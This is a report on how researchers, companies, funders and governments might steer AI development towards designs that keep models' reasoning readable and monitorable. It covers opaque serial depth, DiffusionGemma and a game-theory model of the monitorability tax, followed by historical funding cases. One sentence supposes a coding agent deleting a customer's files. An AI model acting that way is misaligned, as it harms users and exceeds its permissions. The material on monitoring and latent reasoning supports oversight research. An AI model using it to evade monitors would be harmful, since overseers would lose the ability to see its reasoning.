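# How safety-motivated researchers, companies, funders and governments can influence which kind of AI gets built

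## What an AI paradigm is and how influence over one can be judged

AI systems that do similar work can be built in very different ways. Some produce an answer one word at a time and write out their reasoning as they go. Others refine a whole block of text at once, or do much of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. Some answer a question and stop, while others operate a computer for hours with little supervision. Developers may find one kind of system easier to understand, monitor and correct than another, so researchers, companies, funders and governments who worry about harm from AI have an interest in which kind becomes dominant. Several of them have tried to influence this. Judging whether they succeeded requires a definition of what they are trying to change and a way to tell influence from coincidence.

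An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI, defined by four choices: the model's architecture, the training method, where reasoning happens (in readable text or inside the network), and whether the system acts on its own. Many writers use the word more broadly. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts three foundational paradigms in the field's history: symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit representations by formal rules; classical statistical learning; and deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from data. Nearly every system now in dispute falls under deep learning, so this broader definition is too coarse for judging whether concern for safety influenced a choice between two current designs.

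### How current systems work

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called parameters or weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an "attention" mechanism lets the calculation for one token use information from other relevant tokens. The stack outputs probabilities for the next token. The software uses these to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

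A mixture of experts is a variation on this. The model holds many blocks of parameters side by side and sends each token through only a few of them. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 26B A4B has about 26 billion parameters but uses roughly 4 billion for any one token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts text better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers score the model's outputs and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human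 feedback, or RLHF) or from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP. The forum writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

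A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers now train models to produce it because writing out intermediate steps helps with hard problems. Transformers also need it for some calculations, for a structural reason that *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) sets out mathematically. Information moves up through a transformer's layers and can return from the top to the bottom only as a written token. A calculation with more dependent steps than one pass through the layers allows must therefore go through the text, where an overseer can read it.

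Opaque serial depth measures the longest sequence of dependent computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. For a transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, it grows at most in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). The largest Gemma 3 model has an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* steps, so doubling the length of the text raises this bound by only 20 steps. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, and its bound is proportional to (*L* + *T*) log *D*, which grows linearly with the length of the text.

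### Changing one choice at a time

Google DeepMind has built two systems that differ mainly in where the reasoning happens. Gemma 4 26B A4B writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma uses the same base transformer but starts with random tokens and refines them all together in up to 48 passes. Between passes, it carries forward a draft in tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate words. It can consider several words for the same position or revise an early word because of a later one, and its written reasoning may not show any of this.

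Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, worked out how much readability the change costs. If nobody can read the states between passes, the upper bound on opaque serial depth is 608,016 steps, against 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma model, or 28.6 times as many. If the states are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma's. (The larger figure assumes all 48 passes; in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

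To find out which figure is nearer the truth, they reduced the vector at each position to a few likely tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed at their usual level when they kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 0.03. On 800 real user prompts, the tokens above the 0.03 threshold were mostly guesses at the final text at or near that position, while the top-eight sets contained many tokens that made no obvious sense. In separate tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions, the two systems scored about the same.

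The comparison is imperfect because a model that refines a canvas needs somewhat different training from one that predicts the next token, and its attention runs in both directions along the text. Engels and colleagues also use "architecture" to mean everything that happens when the model runs, and in that sense DiffusionGemma's architecture is new. A developer can make each of the four choices separately, but one choice often affects another. For example, adding recurrence to a network changes its architecture and also allows latent reasoning, in which the model reasons in internal numbers that it never writes out.

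Autonomy is a neater case, because a developer can add it without changing any of a model's parameters. The developer surrounds the model with "scaffolding", software that supplies memory, a web browser and a loop for planning and acting. The resulting AI agent has the same architecture, training and chain of thought as the original chatbot. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), however, describes a move towards "model-native" agents, in which developers train planning and tool use into the model itself. Someone who wanted less autonomous systems could once have worked on the scaffolding alone, but with model-native agents they have to influence the training run.

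### Who acts, and by what means

A safety-motivated actor is a researcher, company, funder or government for whom reducing harm from AI is a real reason for a decision, though seldom the only one. For example, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra reuses some layers in a loop to save computation, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

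One workable test in such cases is whether the decision would plausibly have been different if nobody had cared about safety. If a company picks the cheapest design and later finds that it is easy to monitor, safety concerns did not influence the choice. The case for influence is stronger when a company gives up performance or money to keep a model monitorable (a "monitorability tax"), although it may also be protecting its reputation with customers. Documents written before a decision deserve more weight than explanations given afterwards.

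The levers open to these actors fall into eight groups, and each tends to produce its own sort of record.

| Lever | Who usually holds it | Record it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a design | AI companies | Technical reports, internal documents, staff accounts |
| Set a norm | Companies and researchers acting together | Public commitments, and the designs that follow them |
| Publish research | Researchers in companies and universities | Dated papers, citations, later adoption |
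| Release models or tools | Companies, non-profits, academic groups | Downloads and counts of use in research |
| Fund people or projects | Philanthropies and governments | Grant records and careers |
| Supply computing power | Governments and companies | Allocation records, surveys of researchers |
| Regulate | Governments | Legal texts, and calculations of which models they cover |
| Deny an input, such as chips | Governments | Designs from before and after the denial |

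### Three tests and three sizes of effect

A claim that any of these actions had influence depends on whether the action came before the change, whether safety was a real reason for taking it, and what would probably have happened without it.

The test of order depends on when a company made the design decision, which can be months before the public sees the model. A norm that companies announce in the spring cannot explain an architecture that one of them chose the previous autumn.

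The last question is the hardest. It concerns the action's counterfactual influence, which is the difference the action made compared with what would have happened without it. Economists of innovation give some reason to expect that difference to be small. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, introduced the idea of a technological paradigm. Cimoli and Dosi (1994), in *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development*, describe it as a body of knowledge that engineers share, along with a common sense of how to do things and a basic model of the product. A paradigm steers improvement along a path, or trajectory, whatever the market is doing. An example is the progress of aircraft in speed and take-off weight. If rival firms are all following one trajectory, an improvement made by one is likely to be made by another before long. Anyone who claims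 to have had a large influence therefore has to explain why others would not soon have done the same thing.

The distinction between paradigm and trajectory also helps sort effects by size. The largest effect is to change which paradigm wins. A smaller one is to change a feature within the winning paradigm, for example by keeping a transformer's chain of thought readable instead of letting it degrade. The smallest is to change only how soon the same kind of system arrives.

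Changing which paradigm wins is likely to be much easier early on. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) shows why, using the rise of deep learning. A neural network's success in the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest persuaded many researchers that the approach would work elsewhere. Companies then built software for it (PyTorch at Facebook, TensorFlow at Google) and chips suited to its calculations. The field also came to judge models mainly in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Researchers who develop a rival later have to work with tools built for deep learning and are judged on tests that favour it. This also makes it harder to judge what would have happened without an intervention, because the claim that the better design would have won anyway assumes a neutral measure of which design is better.

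Anthropic's recent steps to slow itself down illustrate a timing effect. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks and plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but considered that figure slightly too low. Lifland estimated a larger effect for the 14-day wait if the company keeps it up, with full automation of AI research delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Their result doesn't independently support Lifland's estimates, because they used the same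 forecasting model, which comes from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

These measures easily pass the tests of order and motive. The counterfactual depends entirely on one model of how AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Even if the numbers are right, the company is still building the same kind of system. A delay could affect the design if a safer rival matured in the meantime, but that is unlikely to happen in a few days or weeks.

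### What each kind of evidence can show

Before anyone has tried an action, theory can identify the conditions under which it should work. For example, the argument about transformers and written reasoning establishes that long serial reasoning has to pass through text, but it has no bearing on whether developers will keep using architectures with that property.

Calculation is more specific and can also come early. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a version of the depth measure that an assessor can apply before training begins, using the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. But the result can depend on a judgement, as the two figures for DiffusionGemma, 28.6 and 1.1, show. Many such figures are also upper bounds, which need not fall in the same order as the true depths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models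 probably have lower depth than comparable models without experts, yet Engels and colleagues report a higher bound for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B A4B (21,235) than for the larger Gemma 4 31B (13,750). For calculations about training compute, outsiders must also guess the inputs; Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

In historical cases, the winner is known and the consequences have played out. But there are few such cases, and people tend to write about them from the winner's point of view.

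Company records are the best evidence on motive because they come closest to the actual decision, but they are also the hardest to get. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR saw a good deal of internal material and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company would want to hide its architecture for the same reason. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates computing power. These figures would be useful, but an outsider could not learn from them why the company preferred one architecture to another. So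 when the public record contains no safety reason for a design, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

Usage counts can show that thousands of researchers adopted a model or tool, and when, but not whether they did so for safety, price or habit, or whether they would have used something similar if it hadn't existed. Surveys can collect reasons directly, but people asked whether they need more money or computing power have an interest in saying yes, and few can say reliably what they would have done with it.

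A before-and-after comparison suits actions with a clear date, such as a new export control. It can show that designs changed after the action, but attributing the change to the action also requires a comparison with developers the action did not affect. If they adopted the same design in the same year, the change probably had some other cause.

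## Theory: when safer designs win and when they need help

People who try to influence which kind of AI gets built are applying an older idea, differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He wanted defences against self-replicating nanomachines to be ready before many independent powers could build the machines, and research on vaccines and diagnostics to stay ahead of research on biological weapons.

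*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for governments and funders, inspired by the spread of low-emission energy. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, a defensive technology protects against it without modifying it, and a substitute offers similar benefits with less risk. In AI, a tool for reading a network's internal states would be a safety technology, and software that patches security holes before an AI attacker finds them would be a defensive one. A safer AI paradigm is a substitute, so it has to work well enough for developers to choose it over the riskier one.

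The principle works only if people can foresee what technologies will do and change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues wrote in their 2022 abstract that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Their later claims were more modest. In a December 2023 revision, they presented the approach as one "lens" for generating policy options, and they renamed the paper *Risk-sensitive innovation* for the peer-reviewed version (2024). Neither later abstract repeats the claim about late intervention. That claim matters a good deal for AI because one paradigm already dominates.

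### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI designs, the argument is that somebody will build any design with enough commercial promise, but other people can still affect which design arrives first. On this view, these people can tell in advance which design is safer, and they can help it without helping the dangerous one just as much. The argument also depends on the claim that the safer design won't win in the market without help.

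Bostrom's reason for the opening premise was that no ban is watertight. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive of partial measures, since locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without any direct ban. A defender of the premise could answer that those technologies therefore had no large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks this answer concedes the point, because it means commercial potential is "far from intrinsic to the technology" and public sentiment can change it.

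How far the premise holds depends on how many violations the world can tolerate. Bostrom accepted that imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots. An AI design could resemble either. If most of the danger comes from systems that a few large companies run at scale, moving most of those systems to a safer design would help a lot. That may not be enough if one badly monitored system could do irreversible damage.

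Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014), which the forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes at length, that trying to steer a technology is not futile even if the technology is coming anyway. He grants, for the sake of argument, that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. It still matters when they obtain it, who does so and in what circumstances. He also noticed that scientists oppose funding cuts by arguing that researchers elsewhere would do the work anyway, but almost never use this argument against funding increases, although it equally implies that the extra money is wasted.

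Paul Christiano, quoted in the same summary, argued that speeding up progress in general mostly makes the same things happen sooner. Some people favour faster progress because richer societies have coped better with their problems. Christiano accepted that historical record, but swapping the world of 1800 for the world of 1900 would make one century more pleasant and leave the long run much as it was. Changing the order of events could have a more lasting effect. For AI designs, that depends on whether an early lead lasts. Dotan and Milli's history of deep learning suggests that it can, because tools and tests come to favour the leading design.

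The premise about foresight looks weaker. Nielsen lists five technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways: nuclear second-strike forces, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. Although a missile shield seems defensive, many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's would make an American first strike more likely by giving the country less reason to fear retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it would help people build defences against nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing.

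One defence of the premise is that comparing two AI designs that do the same job is easier than forecasting the effects of a whole technology. Engels and colleagues could run the same monitorability tests on DiffusionGemma and on its ordinary counterpart. But these tests apply to the current version of a design, and a funder who backs a paradigm is betting on versions that don't exist yet. Nielsen advises reassessing such bets regularly, with independent evaluations from diverse sources.

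Help for a safer technology can also speed up less safe ones. Nielsen has argued that some alignment and safety work plausibly brought superintelligence closer. This could happen because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. The usual reply is that relative speed matters most, so a project that accelerates everything may be worthwhile if it accelerates the safer design most. That is reasonable, but it requires an estimate of how much the project would accelerate both the safer design and its competitors, which funders seldom have.

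### When the market is enough

Whether the market needs help depends on who bears the risk. Nielsen uses the term "safety loop" for the way accidents lead to safer products. After several early crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. The loop works well when customers bear a risk themselves and can see it, but badly when the harm falls on other people, arrives late, or is hard to measure. Collective safety then behaves like a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so companies supply too little.

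A safer AI design may benefit both its developer and the public. If readable reasoning helps engineers find out why a coding agent deleted a customer's files, the developer recovers some of what it spent on the design. If it exposes a model's plan to attack someone else's computers, most of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

### The monitorability tax

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) applied this reasoning to models that think in readable text. They work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They worry that models that don't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept to monitorable designs, but each developer might abandon them for fear of losing to its rivals.

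How serious this is depends on the monitorability tax, which for Delaney and colleagues is the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, weighed against the benefit to society. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the term more narrowly, for extra inference compute. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more compute to do so. The extra compute is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't account for any customers lost because the answers take too long.

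Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Broadly, they say that a larger tax calls for a stronger remedy.

| Remedy | When it could work | What is likely to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The tax is small enough for reputation and mutual assurance to offset it | The tax rises, or companies can't tell whether others are complying |
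| Domestic rule | The tax is too large for goodwill, but the main rivals answer to one government | Foreign developers keep the cheaper design |
| International agreement | The tax is so large that a country would lose ground by acting alone | States can't verify compliance or won't accept enforcement |

The voluntary norms so far are undemanding. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training models' written reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal". The recommendation therefore applies most strongly when the tax is close to zero.

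In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) argue that disclosure could make voluntary restraint more robust. Most leading developers appear to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will too. Regular reports on a shared set of measures would provide that assurance and make a decline embarrassing. But Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a substantial fall in monitorability, which it reported, and drew a good deal of criticism. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI could not have known in advance exactly how strong the reaction would be.

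*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic about all three remedies. It considers voluntary restraint fragile because a developer that holds back while others advance risks "strategic elimination", and it expects treaties to run into problems with sovereignty and verification. The paper offers these as assessments, not proofs that the remedies fail.

### A worked example

A small model makes the coordination problem more precise. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers describe no real company.

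In a simple model, six companies can each adopt a safer design. Adopting it costs a company 5 units and brings it 2 units of private benefit, such as easier debugging. Each adopter also gives every company, itself included, 1 unit of shared safety. If *k* companies adopt, each adopter gets *k* + 2 − 5, or *k* − 3, and each company that doesn't adopt gets *k*.

If all six companies adopt, each nets 3. A lone defector gets 5, because it benefits from the safety the other five provide and bears no cost. A company does better by not adopting, whatever the others do, because adoption costs it 5 and returns only 3 in private benefit and its own share of the safety it creates. So all six defect and get 0, although each would be better off if all adopted.

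A penalty above 2 for not adopting the safer design reverses this. Research that cuts the design's cost below 3 also reverses it, because each company then gets back more than it spends even if no other company adopts.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. With *n* companies, a cost *c*, a private benefit *b* and a shared benefit *s* from each adopter to each company, a company adopts of its own accord if *c* < *b* + *s*. Adoption by everyone makes the companies better off if *c* < *b* + *ns*. In the example these limits are 3 and 8:

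- If the cost is below 3, the safer design wins without help.
- If the cost is between 3 and 8, the companies would all gain from a binding agreement, but none will adopt without one.
- If the cost is above 8, the companies lose even when all of them adopt, so they have no reason to agree. A government might still impose the design if it benefits the rest of society enough.

Companies also face this choice again with each new model, which gives voluntary agreements a better chance than in the one-off game. Suppose each company keeps the safer design only as long as all the others do. A defector then gets 5 for one round and 0 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Staying in the agreement is the better choice if the company values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. If the defection stays hidden for two rounds, this threshold rises to about 63%.

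This is why the proposals emphasise verification. Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for all three remedies. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, asks companies to work with outside evaluators on independently verified reports of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models. Competitors could then learn that a company had moved towards latent reasoning without seeing its design. But verification would do little to restrain a company that expects the next model to decide the race, because such a company puts almost no value on later rounds.

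### What the model predicts for each lever

| Lever | Effect in the model | Change needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and open tools | Lower the cost of the safer design | From 5 to below 3 |
| Norms | Add a reputational penalty for holding out | Above 2 |
| Regulation | Adds a legal penalty for holding out | Above 2, with reliable enforcement |
| Subsidies, including computing power given on condition of adoption | Raise the private benefit | From 2 to above 4 |
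| One company's own choice of design | Gives every company 1 unit of safety | None: the other five still prefer to hold out |

These levers differ in who pays and whom they reach. A subsidy large enough to persuade all six companies costs a little over 12 units, and the funder must pay it every round. The only expense of a credible penalty is enforcement, because no company ends up incurring it. Published research is the only lever that works as well on a company outside the agreement, since it changes what that company wants to do. Grants and the movement of researchers act mostly through research, so they take longer. Denying developers an input, such as advanced chips, helps only if the less safe design needs that input more than the safer one does.

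Research can also work against safer designs. If someone makes latent reasoning much more efficient, developers give up more by keeping reasoning readable, and a norm that was once strong enough to prevent the switch may no longer be. External researchers could reduce the harm by finding ways to monitor the new designs. Delaney and colleagues recommend that they start now, in case efforts to preserve today's readable designs fail.

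A lever can also matter without any visible result. If research cuts the cost from 5 to 3.5, still none of the six companies adopts the safer design, so an observer would probably call the research a failure. But it also reduces the penalty needed for adoption from 2 to 0.5, and a weak norm might then be enough. In that case, adoption needed both the research and the norm. Each has full counterfactual influence, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them into shares that add up to 100%.

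### What the model leaves out

The companies in the example know which design is safer, but real companies often don't. Suppose the design is safer with probability *p* and otherwise provides no shared safety. If everyone adopts it, each company's expected payoff is 6*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A large enough penalty would make companies adopt the design even at a lower *p*, and each could then expect a loss. Nielsen's list of disputed technologies is therefore a stronger objection to rules than to research, which can change direction more easily when the evidence changes.

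Some rivals can also stay out. Suppose a domestic rule covers four of the six companies and the other two are abroad. Each covered company nets 1, and each foreign company gets 4. If the rule covers three companies, they only break even, and if it covers two, each loses 1. A domestic rule can therefore be worth having without a treaty, but only if it covers enough of the industry. Exemptions, including those for models below a training-compute threshold, matter because they reduce that coverage.

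These figures probably make the domestic rule look better than it is, because companies in the model don't take customers from each other. In a real market, part of the cost of a safer design is business lost to rivals that kept the cheaper one. That loss would largely disappear if every company adopted the safer design, so full agreement is more valuable than the example implies. Competition for customers would also make defection more tempting, since a lone defector could win business from all the others.

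The choice is also seldom all or nothing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of hybrid designs that keep some of the reasoning visible. Companies that would never agree to ban latent reasoning might agree to limit it.

Perhaps the most important omission is that a design usually costs less as more companies use it, because engineers learn it and suppliers build tools for it. Suppose each adopter lowers the cost for every other company by 1 unit. Once three of the six companies have adopted the design, a fourth faces a cost of 2 units and adopts it without any pressure, and the last two follow. A funder could then briefly subsidise three companies and get all six to adopt the design for good. The same mechanism protects whichever design is already ahead, currently the transformer.

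## History: earlier attempts to choose a computing paradigm

Funders have tried before to promote a new kind of computing over an established one. Japan's government and the US military each spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this in the 1980s, and a Canadian research institute backed neural networks from 2004, when few others did. These funders wanted better science, stronger industries or smarter weapons, not safety. The cases are therefore evidence about how money and timing can affect a paradigm, but not about whether anyone will pay extra for a safer one.

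### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer project and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. According to its *Aim of the Project*, ICOT was betting that future computers would mainly draw logical inferences from stored knowledge. It therefore chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT combined this with parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once.

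*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of Japan's project at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The project produced five models of "parallel inference machine", one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The machines worked, and ICOT reported that a program for proving theorems ran 220 times faster on 256 processors, close to the ideal. It declared the project's initial goal achieved in March 1993.

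Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist outside ICOT who had believed in the approach, concluded that ICOT's applications showed logic programming to be practical but not conclusively superior. ICOT had run short of time to develop applications, but Shapiro thought it mattered more that ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting instead of leaving the work to the people who needed them. Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of AI and another sympathetic outsider, noted that the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Japan's computer manufacturers, who owned ICOT and lent it staff, became disenchanted with it, partly because it worked only in Prolog, a logic programming language outside the mainstream.

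Another, more mundane obstacle was that all the major software ran only on the project's own machines, according to Uchida's insider account, *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994). Around the end of the project, general-purpose parallel computers came onto the market. They were smaller than ICOT's but were expected to offer more power at low cost, and they ran versions of Unix, an operating system that researchers already used. ICOT spent the next two years on a system that translated its programs into the widely used language C, so that they could run on other people's computers.

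By then most of the companies' staff had left the project. The annual budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in the 1991 financial year to 1.3 billion in 1993, and the number of subcontracted company employees fell from 500 to 50. The temporary subsidy was unlikely to tip the wider industry towards logic programming, because companies couldn't run the software without one of ICOT's machines.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that industrial competitiveness was never the project's goal, and that MITI was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. This is a reasonable defence of the spending, but logic programming still remained a minority approach. In a June 1992 story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the *New York Times* said the industry had changed so fast that a path that seemed wise in 1982 no longer matched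 where computing was going. The newspaper also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, and said the US Defense Department had started its own programme partly in response to Japan's.

### Strategic Computing

That programme came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Roland and Shiman (2002), who wrote the main history, also called *Strategic Computing*, eventually obtained accounts showing that DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven years. The figure is a little less exact than it looks, because secret money also passed in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA official thought the two flows roughly cancelled out.

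DARPA bet that it could advance a whole field at once. It would pay for better chips, parallel computers that used those chips, and AI software that ran on those computers, then combine all three. Much of the software would be expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The military would receive a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and systems for planning battles. Ninety-two projects were under way at 60 institutions by the end of 1985.

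The programme's components were never integrated. Roland and Shiman contrast it with the Apollo spacecraft, whose components already existed or were within reach, so managers could concentrate on making them fit together. Machine intelligence depended on components nobody had invented yet. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, had wanted research to reveal which applications were possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed something to sell to Congress and wanted applications to drive the research.

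The self-driving vehicle illustrates the trouble with Cooper's approach. Martin Marietta, the contractor, had to give regular public demonstrations and couldn't risk an embarrassing failure, so it mostly used existing techniques and avoided the new ones that DARPA was funding in universities. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour in a demonstration that required only 10. The next day a review panel arrived, and one researcher on it complained that Martin Marietta was "shopping" for techniques to get through demonstrations. The army had never much wanted the vehicle, and one officer pointed out that it would be an easy target because it was so large, slow and white. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

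Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, said that pursuing AI with the methods of the time was like rowing to the moon. Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989, and parallel computers became the priority. DARPA eventually dropped the goal of machine intelligence in favour of "high performance computing". The programme produced useful speech recognition, some successful military planning software and much faster computers, but it did not create the paradigm it had set out to create.

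*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. The comparison with Japan's ICOT supports this. ICOT kept to one plan for a decade and DARPA went through at least eight management schemes, but neither made its chosen kind of AI prevail. It is therefore hard to blame either result on too much persistence or too little.

### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

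Neural networks, the approach that did prevail, had been held back by a lack of suitable chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. According to Hooker, most of the algorithms needed for deep neural networks existed by 1989, but the approach took about three decades to gain wide acceptance.

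Neural networks with many layers were impractical to train on ordinary processors. These processors are good at carrying out complicated instructions in sequence, but data has to reach them through a single channel from memory. A neural network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, a job that splits into many simple calculations. Researchers had argued for massively parallel hardware since the early 1980s, but most of the special machines that got built suited logic-based AI. Hooker's examples include the Fifth Generation computers and the Connection Machine, which DARPA supported through its Strategic Computing program.

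The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed for video games that does many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s several research groups began to train neural networks on GPUs. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Both governments had therefore been right about parallel computing, but gamers paid for GPUs, the parallel chips that AI came to use. Gamers gave GPU makers a mass market, which the specialised AI machines of the 1980s and 1990s never had. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, over two to three years. A funder whose favoured design needs its own chips has to find that money too, and then enough customers to keep the chips in production.

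Hooker expected specialised chips to make the problem worse. One example is the capsule network, a design for image recognition that tries to correct weaknesses in the standard one. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to language models: chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion. Google DeepMind has since built DiffusionGemma, so the handicap isn't prohibitive, at least for a diffusion model that keeps a transformer at its core. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that influence can run the other way. Researchers can write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. (Governments can also change which chips developers are able to buy, as US export controls do.)

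Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The evidence is strongest that hardware can delay an idea, because much the same algorithms did poorly on one kind of chip and well on another. There is weaker evidence that the winning idea was no better than its rivals. A method that keeps improving as computation gets cheaper has an advantage over one that doesn't, and logic programming did not become dominant even though ICOT gave it plenty of parallel computing power.

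### CIFAR and the revival of neural networks

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) approved a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. According to CIFAR (2024), Geoffrey Hinton proposed it with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others. The programme backed neural networks, which most AI researchers doubted at the time. CIFAR supported a small community of researchers and brought them together, but it built no computers and set no product goals.

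CIFAR's *Our Story* lists "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence" among the institute's successes, and a common version of the claim is that the programme kept neural network research alive. The timing is consistent with this. Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest in 2012, eight years after the programme began, and three of its members, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award. CIFAR had also helped Hinton earlier. He says that a CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason he moved to Canada in 1987, and that it left him time for research alongside teaching.

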